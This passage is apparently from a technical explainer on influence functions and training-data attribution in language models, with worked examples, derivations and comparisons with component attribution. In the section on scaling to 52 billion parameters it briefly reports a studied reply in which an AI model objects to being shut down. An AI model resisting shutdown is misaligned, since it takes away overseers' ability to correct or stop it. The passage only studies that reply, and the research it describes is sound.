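The implicit function theorem guarantees that $\theta(\epsilon)$ exists and varies smoothly near $\epsilon = 0$, as long as $H$ is invertible. Adding a second copy of the example corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/N$, so it changes the logit by about $\mathcal I(m)/N$, and removing the example changes it by about $-\mathcal I(m)/N$. For the mean, with a loss of $\tfrac12(x - \theta)^2$, the Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the 9 is $5 - 9 = -4$, so its influence is again 4. The influences of the 2 and the 4 are −3 and −1, so all three add up to zero. The influences add up to zero for any model at its optimum, because the training gradients add up to zero there.

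*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the formula into deep learning. It uses the loss on a test example in place of the logit, so a positive influence there means that the training example makes the prediction worse. Other researchers define the score by removing the example instead of adding weight to it, which reverses the sign again.

### Why the inverse Hessian appears

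The gradient $\nabla\ell_m$ describes how the example affects the parameters. If the model already predicts the example almost perfectly, the gradient is small and the example has little influence. Koh and Liang point out that examples with a high loss have more influence, so outliers can dominate a model's parameters.

The parameters already minimized the average loss over the training examples, so moving them away from that minimum creates an opposing pull. The opposing pull grows as the parameters move, at a rate given by $H$, and the movement stops once the two pulls balance. The parameters therefore move only slightly in directions where the average loss curves steeply, and much further in directions where it is almost flat.

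Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, and the example's gradient is $(-1, -1)$. The parameters move at rates of 0.1 and 10. If the logit depends equally on both, with a gradient of $(1, 1)$, the influence is 10.1, and nearly all of it comes from the second parameter. Without the inverse Hessian, the score would be 2, with equal shares from both.

Koh and Liang show, in a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, that many training images of a 7 make the model less sure a test image is a 7, because they look so different from it. An estimate without the inverse Hessian misses this effect. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images is never negative either. As a result, every training image of a 7 appears to help the model recognise the test image, and every 1 appears to hurt.

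The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has $10^{18}$ entries, so we can't store or invert it. Koh and Liang instead compute the product $H^{-1}\nabla z$ once for each prediction and take its dot product with the gradient of every training example. They find the product iteratively, using the Hessian-vector trick described earlier for activations. One of their two algorithms, LiSSA, samples a single training example at each step. With 55,000 training images, ten runs of 5,000 steps gave accurate results, and one run was enough to identify the most influential images.

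Koh and Liang compared influence-function estimates with the results of leave-one-out retraining for the 500 most influential training images in a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and the two matched closely. They also tested a convolutional network, but after removing each image they continued training from the existing parameters instead of retraining from scratch.

### Where the assumptions fail

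The derivation assumes that the loss has a single optimum, that training reached it, and that the change in the training example's weight is small. Neural networks generally violate the first two assumptions. They have many equally good optima, so the loss is flat in some directions, $H$ has no inverse, and a new training run may reach a different optimum. Developers also stop training before the gradient reaches zero, to save computation or avoid overfitting. At such a point $H$ can have negative eigenvalues, meaning the loss curves downwards in some directions.

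Researchers usually replace $H$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$, which is computed as if the model's outputs were linear in its parameters and never has negative eigenvalues. They then add a damping constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue so that the matrix is invertible. Damping also limits how far the parameters move in flat directions. In the two-parameter example, damping of 0.1 would cut the influence from 10.1 to about 5.1.

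In 2020 Basu and colleagues found that the resulting estimates often failed to predict the outcome of retraining, and called influence functions in deep learning fragile. Two years later, Bae, Ng and colleagues, in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the discrepancy into five parts:

- **Warm start.** The formula describes continued training from the current parameters, while leave-one-out retraining starts from scratch and may reach a different optimum.
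- **Proximity.** Damping penalises movement away from the current parameters.
- **Non-convergence.** If training stopped early, a retrained model also changes because it has trained for longer.
- **Linearisation.** The formula extrapolates from a derivative.
- **Solver error.** The algorithm computes the inverse only approximately.

They measured all five parts on networks for tabular data, images and text, by comparing the networks' outputs. The first three parts accounted for most of the discrepancy in every network. In a small two-layer language model, non-convergence contributed most. Linearisation causes large errors for activations, but it mattered little here because removing one example out of thousands is a small change. The linearisation error grew sharply when they removed larger shares of the training data.

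### The proximal Bregman response

Bae and colleagues call the first three parts gaps and not errors, because they reflect a difference between two questions. They constructed a training problem that influence estimates do describe accurately, and named its solution the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $\theta_s$ be the parameters at which training actually stopped. The new parameters minimise

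$$\frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta_s) + \epsilon\,\ell_m(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta - \theta_s\rVert^2$$

The first term measures how far the model's predictions on the training data have moved from those it made at $\theta_s$. For a language model, $D_i$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, summed over the tokens of example $i$. The second term gives example $m$ its extra weight, and the third keeps the parameters close to $\theta_s$.

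With $\epsilon = 0$, the minimum is exactly $\theta_s$, whether or not training had converged. Repeating the derivation from there gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_m$$

The PBRF is the repaired formula without approximations. It describes how the model would change if we gave one training example more weight while keeping the model's other predictions as steady as possible.

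The table shows how well influence estimates for five networks trained on handwritten digits correlated with measured changes in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer MLP | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues removed only 20 examples per network, so the exact values in the first two columns mean little, but their contrast with the last column is clear.

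Whether the PBRF is a good substitute for retraining depends on the purpose of the estimate. Bae and colleagues show that it can be used to find mislabelled examples. They also argue that when training stopped early, it isolates the effect of an example better than retraining does, because retraining mixes in the effect of extra training. But if the goal is to learn what a model would have been like without a certain book in its training data, the relevant comparison is with retraining, and a high correlation between an influence estimate and the PBRF doesn't show that the estimate predicts the result of retraining.

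### Scaling to 52 billion parameters

Until 2023, the largest model anyone had applied influence functions to was an image model with 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. LiSSA can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and has to start over for every prediction. The paper replaced LiSSA with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which approximates $G$ in a form that is easy to invert.

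EK-FAC relies on the structure of the gradient for a single weight matrix. If the matrix receives the vector $a$ and the gradient with respect to its output is $\delta$, then the gradient with respect to its weights at one token is the product $\delta a^\top$.

1. Treat the layers as independent, so that $G$ splits into one block per weight matrix.
2. Treat $a$ and $\delta$ as independent within each block. The block then factors into two much smaller matrices, $A$, the average of $aa^\top$, and $S$, the average of $\delta\delta^\top$.
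3. Find the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$. Combined in pairs, they give a set of directions for the whole block.
4. Measure the average squared gradient along each of these directions and use it as the curvature there. This step is the eigenvalue correction, which plain K-FAC omits.
5. Add the damping constant to each curvature and divide by the result.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the full block would have $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ entries, while $A$ and $S$ have about 17 million and 268 million. Fitting them takes a lot of computation but happens only once per model. The gradients in steps 2 and 4 come from tokens sampled from the model's predictions, not from the real next tokens, because sampling this way makes their average equal to $G$.

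The remaining step is to compute the gradient of every candidate training sequence. Doing this for the whole training corpus would take as much computation as training the model. Grosse and colleagues tried using word overlap to select 10,000 candidates, but this filter misses cases where a model generalises between texts that share few words. For most of their results, they searched at least 10 million unfiltered sequences and compressed the gradients of the predictions so that one search could cover hundreds of predictions.

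They found that influence was spread widely. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the prediction. Adding a copy of a single sequence rarely raised the log-probability of a whole reply by more than an estimated 0.1. One of the replies they studied came from an AI assistant that objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential sequences shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the reply but had little to do with it. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer is reluctant to lose its crew. (They could also split influence by layer and token, which a later section covers.)

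Grosse and colleagues tested the accuracy of EK-FAC by comparing it with the PBRF on small networks and on the 810-million-parameter model. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster, and both were more accurate than a plain dot product of gradients. The researchers did not compare EK-FAC with retraining, and they expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of a new circuit. The results for the 52-billion-parameter model therefore rest on the assumptions that EK-FAC's accuracy carries over from a much smaller model and that the PBRF captures what matters about training.

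### Rescaled influence functions

The estimated change in the mean was too small because the formula kept the curvature contributed by the 9. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects this by leaving the removed example out of the Hessian. Each of the three numbers adds 1 to the curvature of the total loss. The classical estimate divides the gradient of −4 by 3, which gives a change of −1.33. The rescaled estimate divides it by 2, which gives a change of −2 and a mean of exactly 3.

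Inverting a new Hessian for every example would take too much computation. For linear and logistic regression, there is a shortcut:

$$\text{rescaled estimate} = \frac{\text{classical estimate}}{1 - h_i}$$

Here $h_i$ is the training example's leverage, roughly the share of the curvature that comes from that example. In the illustration with the mean, $h_i$ is one third.

Rubinstein and Hopkins trained logistic regressions on features of images, sounds and emails, and removed between 0.1 and 5 percent of the training data. The classical estimate was usually too small, while the rescaled one stayed close to the result of retraining. The two estimates differed most when the model had many parameters relative to the number of examples. They agreed under strong regularisation, because the regulariser then contributes much more to the curvature than any single example does.

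For a group of examples, both methods add up the individual estimates, so the rescaled estimate is no longer exact. If we remove both 4 and 9, the true mean is 2, the rescaled estimate is 3.5 and the classical estimate is 4. The correction also addresses only one source of error and can't close the three gaps that Bae and colleagues found to be the largest in neural networks. Rubinstein and Hopkins did not test it on language models.

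### Randomness in training

Two training runs on identical data give different models, because the initial parameters and the order of the examples are random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) therefore treats the trained model as a random draw, and defines an example's influence as the change in the whole distribution of trained models when that example is removed from the training data. In one of the paper's regression tasks, removing a certain data point made predictions vary much more between runs but barely changed their average, so a measure based on averages would have ranked that point as unimportant.

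They also offer a different explanation for the poor match with leave-one-out retraining, which they describe as "not broken, just noisy". Suppose that logits vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 and that removing an example shifts the average by 0.001. Measuring this shift with a standard error of half its size would take 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it. A single retraining run per example, as in the experiments of Bae and colleagues, would show almost no correlation even with a perfect estimate of the average shift. Low correlations with single runs are therefore weak evidence against influence functions. The gaps that Bae and colleagues identified still remain, since a model that stopped training early differs systematically from one that trained for longer.

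Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derive the formula without assuming a single optimum. They start from unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example's weight through every step of training. For ordinary gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the response $r_t$ of the parameters after $t$ steps obeys

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\, r_t - \eta\,\nabla\ell_m$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian at that step. Each step adds a new push from the example, while the curvature pulls back part of the response so far. If the parameters settle down, so does the response, at $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_m$. For the mean with a step size of 0.1, the response to the 9 is 2.6 after 10 steps and 3.98 after 50, on its way to 4. Stopping early has much the same effect as damping, as Bae and colleagues note. Here, damping of 0.54 would also give 2.6.

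The proof covers training with random batches and a shrinking step size. It requires the parameters to converge to a local minimum quickly enough, and it leaves out any response in directions where the loss is flat. In a small network that predicted the strength of concrete, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions hardly mattered. The result explains why influence functions can work without a single optimum, but it doesn't guarantee that they work for a particular language model, because language model training usually stops well short of convergence.

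### Tests against retraining in language models

Because the effect of one example is hard to measure, tests on language models usually remove many at once. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, retrained GPT-2 on random subsets of a small Wikipedia corpus. They added up the influences of the examples in each subset and compared the ranking of these totals with the ranking of the measured outcomes. EK-FAC predicted the outcomes best among the tested methods that can scale to billions of parameters.

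Another test is to remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain the model and measure how much worse it gets. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues did this in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) for four sentences generated by a small model trained on novels. They removed up to 100 passages per sentence, 0.6 percent of the training data. The retrained model gave the sentences a lower probability when the removed passages were chosen by their own method than when they were chosen by TrackStar, an influence method that works with compressed gradients, or by two text-search methods.

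Their method briefly trains the model towards and away from the generated sentence, then looks for the training passages whose loss changes most. This is closely related to an influence function. Because $H$ is symmetric, training on an example affects a prediction as much as training on that prediction affects the example, to first order. The test used only four sentences, so it is weak evidence about which method is better in general.

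Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked whether high-scoring examples have anything to do with the behaviour they are supposed to explain. They chose four grammatical patterns, such as the match between "boy" and "himself", and a large set of facts, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of. For each, they did the following:

1. Find all the training sentences that contain the pattern or mention both parts of the fact.
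2. Train one GPT-2-type model on all the data and another without those sentences.
3. Keep the test items that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
4. Compute influence scores for those items in the first model, and count how many of the ten top-scoring sentences are among those that the second model never saw.

The largest models were trained on 5.6 billion tokens. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the top ten came from the removed set. The figure was at most 51 percent for two other patterns and 30 percent for "himself" and similar words. A standard keyword search scored 100 percent on the "himself" pattern, matched the best influence method on another, and did worse on the rest. K-FAC was the most reliable of the three influence methods, and the method that ignored curvature was the weakest.

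Facts were harder, with at most 35 percent. In the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19 percent of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, while 66 percent mentioned just one, such as Paris without France. Some of these single mentions are probably mistakes, because the researchers rescaled all gradients to the same length, which favours very short texts such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." But others may influence the model's predictions. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, so the models had evidently learned many of these facts from other text.

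Similarly, for grammar, many of the high-scoring sentences outside the removed set were related to the pattern, for example "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) tests the effect of removing such sentences. According to Sindlinger and colleagues' summary, removing the most influential of them lowered accuracy on 15 grammatical patterns more than removing the same number of random sentences did. This is direct evidence that the scores identify useful examples that a search for the pattern would miss, though it comes only from models trained on 100 million words or fewer.

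Retraining much larger models takes too much compute. Heo and colleagues tested their gradient compression method on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so they could only measure how well the compressed scores agreed with those of EK-FAC. A single uncompressed gradient in these models takes up to 62 gigabytes. On GPT-2, compressed scores that agreed better with EK-FAC also tended to predict the results of retraining better, with a rank correlation of 0.95 when agreement was judged by the top of the ranking. This supports using agreement with EK-FAC to test compression, but it can't reveal errors that EK-FAC itself makes in a large model.

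## What the two methods share and where they differ

Gradient-times-activation scores and influence functions are both derivatives of a logit with respect to a weight. For components, the weight is the gate $\gamma_c$ that multiplies the output of component $c$. For training data, it is a number $w_m$ that multiplies the loss on example $m$ during training. All these weights equal 1 in the model we actually have, and both methods extrapolate from there in a straight line:

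$$z(\gamma) \approx z + \sum_c s_c\,(\gamma_c - 1), \qquad s_c = h_c \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial h_c}$$

$$z(w) \approx z + \sum_m \frac{\mathcal I(m)}{N}\,(w_m - 1), \qquad \mathcal I(m) = -\nabla_\theta z^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_m$$

Setting one weight to 0 removes that component or that example. (The factor $1/N$ appears because the training loss is an average over $N$ examples.)

Component scores in a normalised transformer sum to zero, and so do the influences of all training examples on a model at its optimum. Multiplying every gate by the same positive factor leaves the logit unchanged. Multiplying every example's weight by the same positive factor does too, because scaling the loss does not move its minimum (unless training adds a separate penalty on the parameters). The logit is therefore homogeneous of degree 0 in the gates and in the example weights, so by Euler's theorem,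 each set of scores sums to zero. This means that neither a component score nor an influence is a share of the logit.

Both methods also estimate the effect of removing a group by adding up individual scores, so both can miss redundancy. Removing one of two copies of a page from the training data may change little, as may removing one of two redundant heads. Zhang and colleagues note in *Towards Unified Attribution* that influence functions give duplicates identical scores. One remedy in both fields is the Shapley value, which averages an item's effect over all the sets of other items it could join, but it takes far more computation.

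The choice of target matters for attribution to training data as it does for attribution to components. For sentence pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted each training sentence's influence on the wrong version from its influence on the right version, much as component attribution can use the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The subtraction was essential for "himself" and for words like "anymore" that need a negation. For facts and the other two grammatical patterns, ranking training sentences by their influence on the right version alone gave fairly similar results.

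Training examples have a clearer baseline than activations do. A weight of 0 means that the example is not in the data, whereas an activation of zero may be a value that never occurs. But we can also compare an example with an altered copy of itself. Koh and Liang move a small weight from an example $m$ to its altered version $m'$, which changes the parameters at the rate

$$-H^{-1}\,(\nabla \ell_{m'} - \nabla \ell_m)$$

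Influence functions could estimate, for instance, what would happen if a training sentence placed the Colosseum in Paris. They work for text, even though words can't change by tiny amounts, because only the weights change gradually. Activation patching similarly tests what would happen if an activation were different.

### Why only one formula has an inverse Hessian

The forward pass computes every activation explicitly. Given the gates, it produces the logit in a fixed series of steps, and gradient-times-activation applies the chain rule backward through those steps. Influence functions instead treat the trained parameters as defined implicitly, by the condition that the gradient of the training loss is zero.

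A one-variable example shows the difference. Let $u = v^3 + v$. If we choose $v = 1$ and compute $u$, we get $u = 2$, and $u$ changes $3v^2 + 1 = 4$ times as fast as $v$. If we instead choose $u = 2$ and solve for $v$, we get $v = 1$, and $v$ changes a quarter as fast as $u$. We can find this second rate without a formula for $v$, but we have to divide by 4.

With many unknowns, the division becomes multiplication by an inverse matrix. The implicit function theorem requires the matrix of derivatives of the equations with respect to the unknowns to be invertible. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) states the theorem in full. Here the unknowns are the parameters and the equations set the gradient of the training loss to zero, so the matrix is the Hessian of that loss.

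Training can also be treated as a series of explicit steps. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) treats the whole training run as one long computation that starts from the weights $w$, and backpropagates through all of it. This gives the exact derivative without an inverse Hessian or the assumption that training converged. The classical formula needs the inverse Hessian only because it uses the endpoint of training and not the steps that led there. If training converges to a minimum, the two derivatives agree under the conditions of the proof by Mlodozeniec and colleagues.

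The exact derivative predicts the results of retraining very well. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets containing 1 percent of the training data and compared predicted with actual test losses. For an image classifier, the rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, trained on instruction data, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance.

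These results hold under two conditions. First, retraining has to use the same random initial parameters and the same order of examples, so that the model depends only on the weights given to the training examples. Second, training has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in those weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, so researchers have to modify them first.

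Component attribution meets the first condition because running a model twice on the same prompt gives the same logits, apart from small numerical differences. For training runs that each use a new random seed, Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error into error in predicting the average result, which a better method could remove, and variance between runs, which no method of attributing results to data could remove.

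### What each method estimates and how to check it

| | Gradient times activation | Influence function |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | One component's output on one prompt | One example's weight in training |
| What stays fixed | Prompt, parameters, other gates | Prompt, architecture, other examples' weights |
| What responds | Later activations | The parameters, and through them all activations |
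| Counterfactual | The same model without the component's output | A model trained without the example |
| Direct test | Ablation or patching | Retraining |
| Cost | One forward and one backward pass for all components | One curvature fit per model, one inverse-Hessian product per prediction, one gradient per candidate example |
| Second derivatives | Optional correction | Part of the formula |

Testing a component score directly takes far less compute than testing an influence estimate. Measuring one component's effect takes about one forward pass and gives an exact answer for that prompt. Zhang and colleagues could therefore patch a small sample of neurons and use the measured errors to correct the other estimates. The same strategy for pretraining data would need a new training run for every measured example, or many runs to average out the randomness. As a result, we know much more about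 the errors of component scores in large models than about the errors of influence functions.

The main error in component scores comes from linear extrapolation, while the main error in influence functions comes from the gap between the Hessian formula and the actual training run.

The two methods also differ in how many backward passes they need. All of a model's components take part in computing the logit, so one backward pass gives the gradients for all of them. Each training example has its own loss, and the usual influence method computes a separate gradient for each. Backpropagating through training would cover every example in one pass, but *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that one such gradient takes about as much compute as training itself, and each prediction needs its own.

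### Two uses of second derivatives

The influence formula and Zhang and Wang's correction to component scores both use a Hessian, which is a matrix of second derivatives. The correction multiplies by the Hessian of the target logit with respect to an activation, so strong curvature makes the correction larger. The influence formula multiplies by the inverse of the training loss's Hessian with respect to the parameters, so strong curvature makes a training example's influence smaller.

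To correct an influence estimate in the way that Zhang and Wang correct a component score, we would need the second derivative with respect to the example's weight. The mean of 2, 4 and 9 shows how this works. Giving the 9 extra weight $\epsilon$ changes the mean by

$$\frac{4\epsilon}{1+\epsilon} \approx 4\epsilon - 4\epsilon^2$$

Removing the 9 means setting $\epsilon = -\tfrac13$. The first term lowers the estimated mean from 5 to 3.67, and the second lowers it to 3.22; the true value is 3. The ordinary influence function uses only the first term. It contains an inverse Hessian, but it uses those second derivatives of the loss to compute a first derivative of the logit.

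### The same ingredients in a linear layer

Most of the parameters in a transformer belong to linear layers, $y = Wa$, where $a$ is the layer's input. Let $d$ be the gradient of the target logit with respect to the output $y$. The gradient with respect to the weight matrix is then the outer product $d a^{\top}$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $d_i a_j$. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad a = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad d = \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

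The output is $y = (1, 4)$, so output times gradient is $1 \times 0.5 + 4 \times (-1) = -3.5$. The weight gradient is

$$d a^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 1\\ -1 & -2\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying each weight by its gradient and summing the products gives $0.5 + 0 - 2 - 2 = -3.5$ again. The two scores agree because a gate on the weights multiplies $y$ by the same factor as a gate on the output. In a transformer, the layer uses the same weights at every position, so the score for the weights equals the sum of the output's scores over all positions. If the layer has a bias, the bias contributes to the output's score but not to the score for $W$.

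Now take a training example that gives the layer the input $a' = (2, 1)$, with a loss gradient of $d' = (1, 1)$ at the output. The dot product of the two weight gradients factors into two smaller dot products:

$$\langle d a^{\top},\, d' a'^{\top}\rangle = (a \cdot a')(d \cdot d') = 4 \times (-0.5) = -2$$

A gradient descent step of size $\eta$ on this example subtracts $\eta\, d' a'^{\top}$ from $W$, which raises the logit by $2\eta$ to first order. With $\eta = 0.1$, the output on the test prompt moves from $(1, 4)$ to $(0.6, 3.6)$, which raises the logit by $-0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.2$ if $d$ stays constant.

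Both scores use activations and backpropagated gradients, but they combine them differently. The component score multiplies an activation by a gradient from the same prompt. The gradient dot product multiplies an activation by an activation and a gradient by a gradient, each time taking one from the prompt and one from the training example. The first factor, $a \cdot a'$, is large if the two texts give the layer similar inputs, and the second is large if the test logit and the training loss depend on the layer's output in similar ways. If either factor is zero, a gradient step on the example has no first-order effect on the logit through this layer. When the inputs are similar, a negative second factor raises the logit, because training moves the layer's output against the loss gradient.

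This identity saves a lot of memory. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the weight gradient at one token has 16.8 million entries, while $a$ and $d$ together have 8,192. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) calls the trick a "ghost dot-product" and uses it to get the dot products between all pairs of examples in a batch from a single backward pass. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) describes the alternative, storing a full gradient for every example in the batch, as prohibitive in memory.

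For texts with many tokens, the dot product becomes a sum over pairs of positions:

$$\sum_{t,\,t'} (a_t \cdot a'_{t'})(d_t \cdot d'_{t'})$$

The separate vectors take up less memory than the full gradient only when the text is short enough. In the layer just described, the vectors for a text of 2,048 tokens contain as many numbers as the full gradient. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for data attribution, supports both forms because which one is more efficient depends on the operation and the shape of the layer. Keeping the positions separate also lets a user trace influence to single tokens. The library can also adjust gradients for the optimiser. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each entry of the gradient, so the increase of $2\eta$ holds only for plain gradient descent.

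### Where the inverse Hessian enters the product

K-FAC approximates a layer's curvature by two small matrices, $A$ for the inputs and $S$ for the output gradients. The influence of the training example through the layer is then

$$-(a^{\top} A^{-1} a')(d^{\top} S^{-1} d')$$

Liu, Serrà and colleagues write out the same factorisation for image generators in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026). Each inverse reduces the contribution of directions that are strong across the training data.

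This can reverse the sign. Suppose $A$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, $S$ has 0.25 and 1, and both have zeros elsewhere. The first factor becomes $2/4 + 2/1 = 2.5$, and the second becomes $0.5/0.25 - 1/1 = 1$. The influence is −2.5, so extra weight on the example lowers the logit, although a single gradient step would raise it. Training on the example lowers both outputs. Lowering the first output lowers the logit, and lowering the second raises it. Without $S$, the second effect is stronger. Including $S$ makes the first effect stronger because the training loss usually depends only weakly on the first output, so the weights that produce it can move further before the gradients from other examples offset the change.

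Damping adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature of each combination of an input and an output direction, so the result no longer splits into two factors. In the example, the four curvatures are 1, 4, 0.25 and 1. Adding 1 to each changes the influence from −2.5 to +0.1, so the choice of damping can decide whether a training example appears to help or hurt. With very heavy damping, the ranking matches that of the plain gradient dot product.

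The accuracy of the inverse also matters. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) computes the inverse product with its own method, ASTRA, and reports a particularly large improvement over EK-FAC on an image classifier.

Liu and colleagues also trained a small network to reproduce the rankings from the image generator's activations alone. The small network needs no backward pass and takes four to five orders of magnitude less computation per generated image, while keeping most of the accuracy. For those models, at least, activations contain most of the information needed to rank training images, but the small network had to learn from gradient-based scores first.

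### One family of methods or three fields

*Towards Unified Attribution* argues that attribution to input features, training data and components differs mainly in perspective, and that the methods for all three rely on the same techniques. The table lists some of the paper's examples.

| Technique | Input features | Training data | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or change one item | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Activation patching |
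| Shapley value | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Learn a mask | Learned input masks | — | Subnetwork pruning |
| First derivatives | Gradient times input | Gradient dot product | Attribution patching |
| Second derivatives | Integrated Hessians | Influence functions | — |
| Follow a path | Integrated gradients | TracIn | Attribution path patching |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

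TracIn adds up gradient dot products over the course of training. Datamodels fits a linear model to the results of many removals of training examples, and COAR does the same for model components.

Zhang and colleagues suggest finding new methods by filling the empty cells, and name the Hessian for components as a candidate. Zhang and Wang filled that cell a year later with a curvature correction that uses Hessian-vector products. They cite influence functions as evidence that such products are practical in large networks. In further tests on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-1B, the correction reduced the error by roughly 78 to 90 percent, whether they replaced activations with zero, values from another prompt or values from a prompt with a random token. In one run on Pythia-1B with unusually large changes, it reduced the error by only 12 percent.

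They also applied Integrated Hessians, which the table lists for input features, to components. It was less accurate than their correction on all nine tasks where they could compare the two. Integrated Hessians measures interactions between features, and it gives the curvature term half the weight that correcting a Taylor expansion requires. So a method that works in one column of the table may need changes before it works in another.

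The row for second derivatives also groups methods that do different things. As the example of the mean showed, influence functions are first-order in the weight of an example, just as attribution patching is first-order in the weight of a component. Zhang and Wang's correction is second-order in the weight of a component, so although it fills the empty cell, it isn't the component version of an influence function.

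*Towards Unified Attribution* also presents the opposing view that the three fields have different purposes and are better kept separate. Researchers who attribute predictions to training data often want to select better data, so they need to compare their methods with other ways of choosing a training set. Researchers who study components want to reverse-engineer the model's algorithm, and pruning is a natural comparison for their methods. Zhang and colleagues accept that such comparisons are easier within a field, but argue that a shared view leads to new methods.

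The two methods use similar algebra, so gradient dot products, Hessian-vector products and contrastive targets carry over between them with little change. Evidence of accuracy does not carry over, because the methods predict the results of different experiments. Gradient-times-activation attribution predicts the effect of patching activations, such as the output of a particular head, and influence functions predict the effect of retraining the model, so a close match with one experiment is not evidence about the other.

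### Two meanings of "influence"

Some papers use the word "influence" for scores that involve no training data. Shu and colleagues define the influence of an SAE latent as the change in the model's prediction when they set the latent to zero, and they estimate it by gradient times activation. They checked these scores by intervening on a fixed model, which doesn't show where the model learned its answers. In one test, they removed the ten most influential latents for a question and inserted those for another question about the same passage. The model then gave the other question's answer 8 percent of the time, compared with 4.6 percent when they chose latents by activation alone.

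Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, use the word for tokens of the prompt. If $x_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, $y$ is the final normalised vector and $v$ is a direction of interest, they define

$$\text{Influence}_t = \left\lVert v^{\top} \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert$$

This score is the largest movement of $y$ along $v$ that a small change of fixed size in $x_t$ can cause. When $v$ is the unembedding vector of the target token, the score equals the length of the target logit's gradient. It differs from gradient times activation too, because it is never negative and does not multiply the gradient by the activation. In one example, Llama 3.2 links "liberal" to "Columbia" in the prompt and "conservative" to "the South". These links may reflect associations in the training data, but the score does not identify any training document.

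One version of the method, Fisher Scope, comes surprisingly close to the mathematics of influence functions. It measures how a small change $\delta$ in a token's embedding affects the whole predicted distribution. The first derivative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero at the original prompt, so the leading term is

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} J^{\top} \big(\text{diag}(p) - p p^{\top}\big) J\, \delta$$

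where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $J$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the embedding. If we take the derivatives with respect to the parameters and average over the training text, the matrix in the middle of this expression becomes the Gauss–Newton matrix that Grosse and colleagues use in place of the Hessian. Fisher Scope takes the main direction of change in the distribution and measures how strongly each token affects it, whereas an influence function needs the inverse of the whole matrix.

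The quickest way to tell which meaning of "influence" a paper uses is to check whether the parameters change. They stay fixed when the paper measures the influence of latents or prompt tokens, but change when it measures the influence of training examples.

### Why a component score doesn't identify a training source

A component score depends on the training data only through the final parameters, so different data can lead to the same score. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, training sets it to the mean of the data, and the logit is $z = \theta x$. On a prompt with $x = 2$, training on 2, 4 and 9 gives $\theta = 5$ and $z = 10$. Training on 5, 5 and 5 gives the same model, so its only component outputs 10 and scores 10 in both cases. But the training examples' influences on the logit are −6, −2 and 8 in the first case and all zero in the second.

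The reverse can also happen. If the matrix $W$ in the linear layer were zero, the layer's output and score would both be zero. The gradient dot product would still be −2 as long as $a$, $d$, $a'$ and $d'$ stayed the same, because it doesn't depend directly on $W$. The training example could therefore raise the logit through a layer that currently contributes nothing to it.

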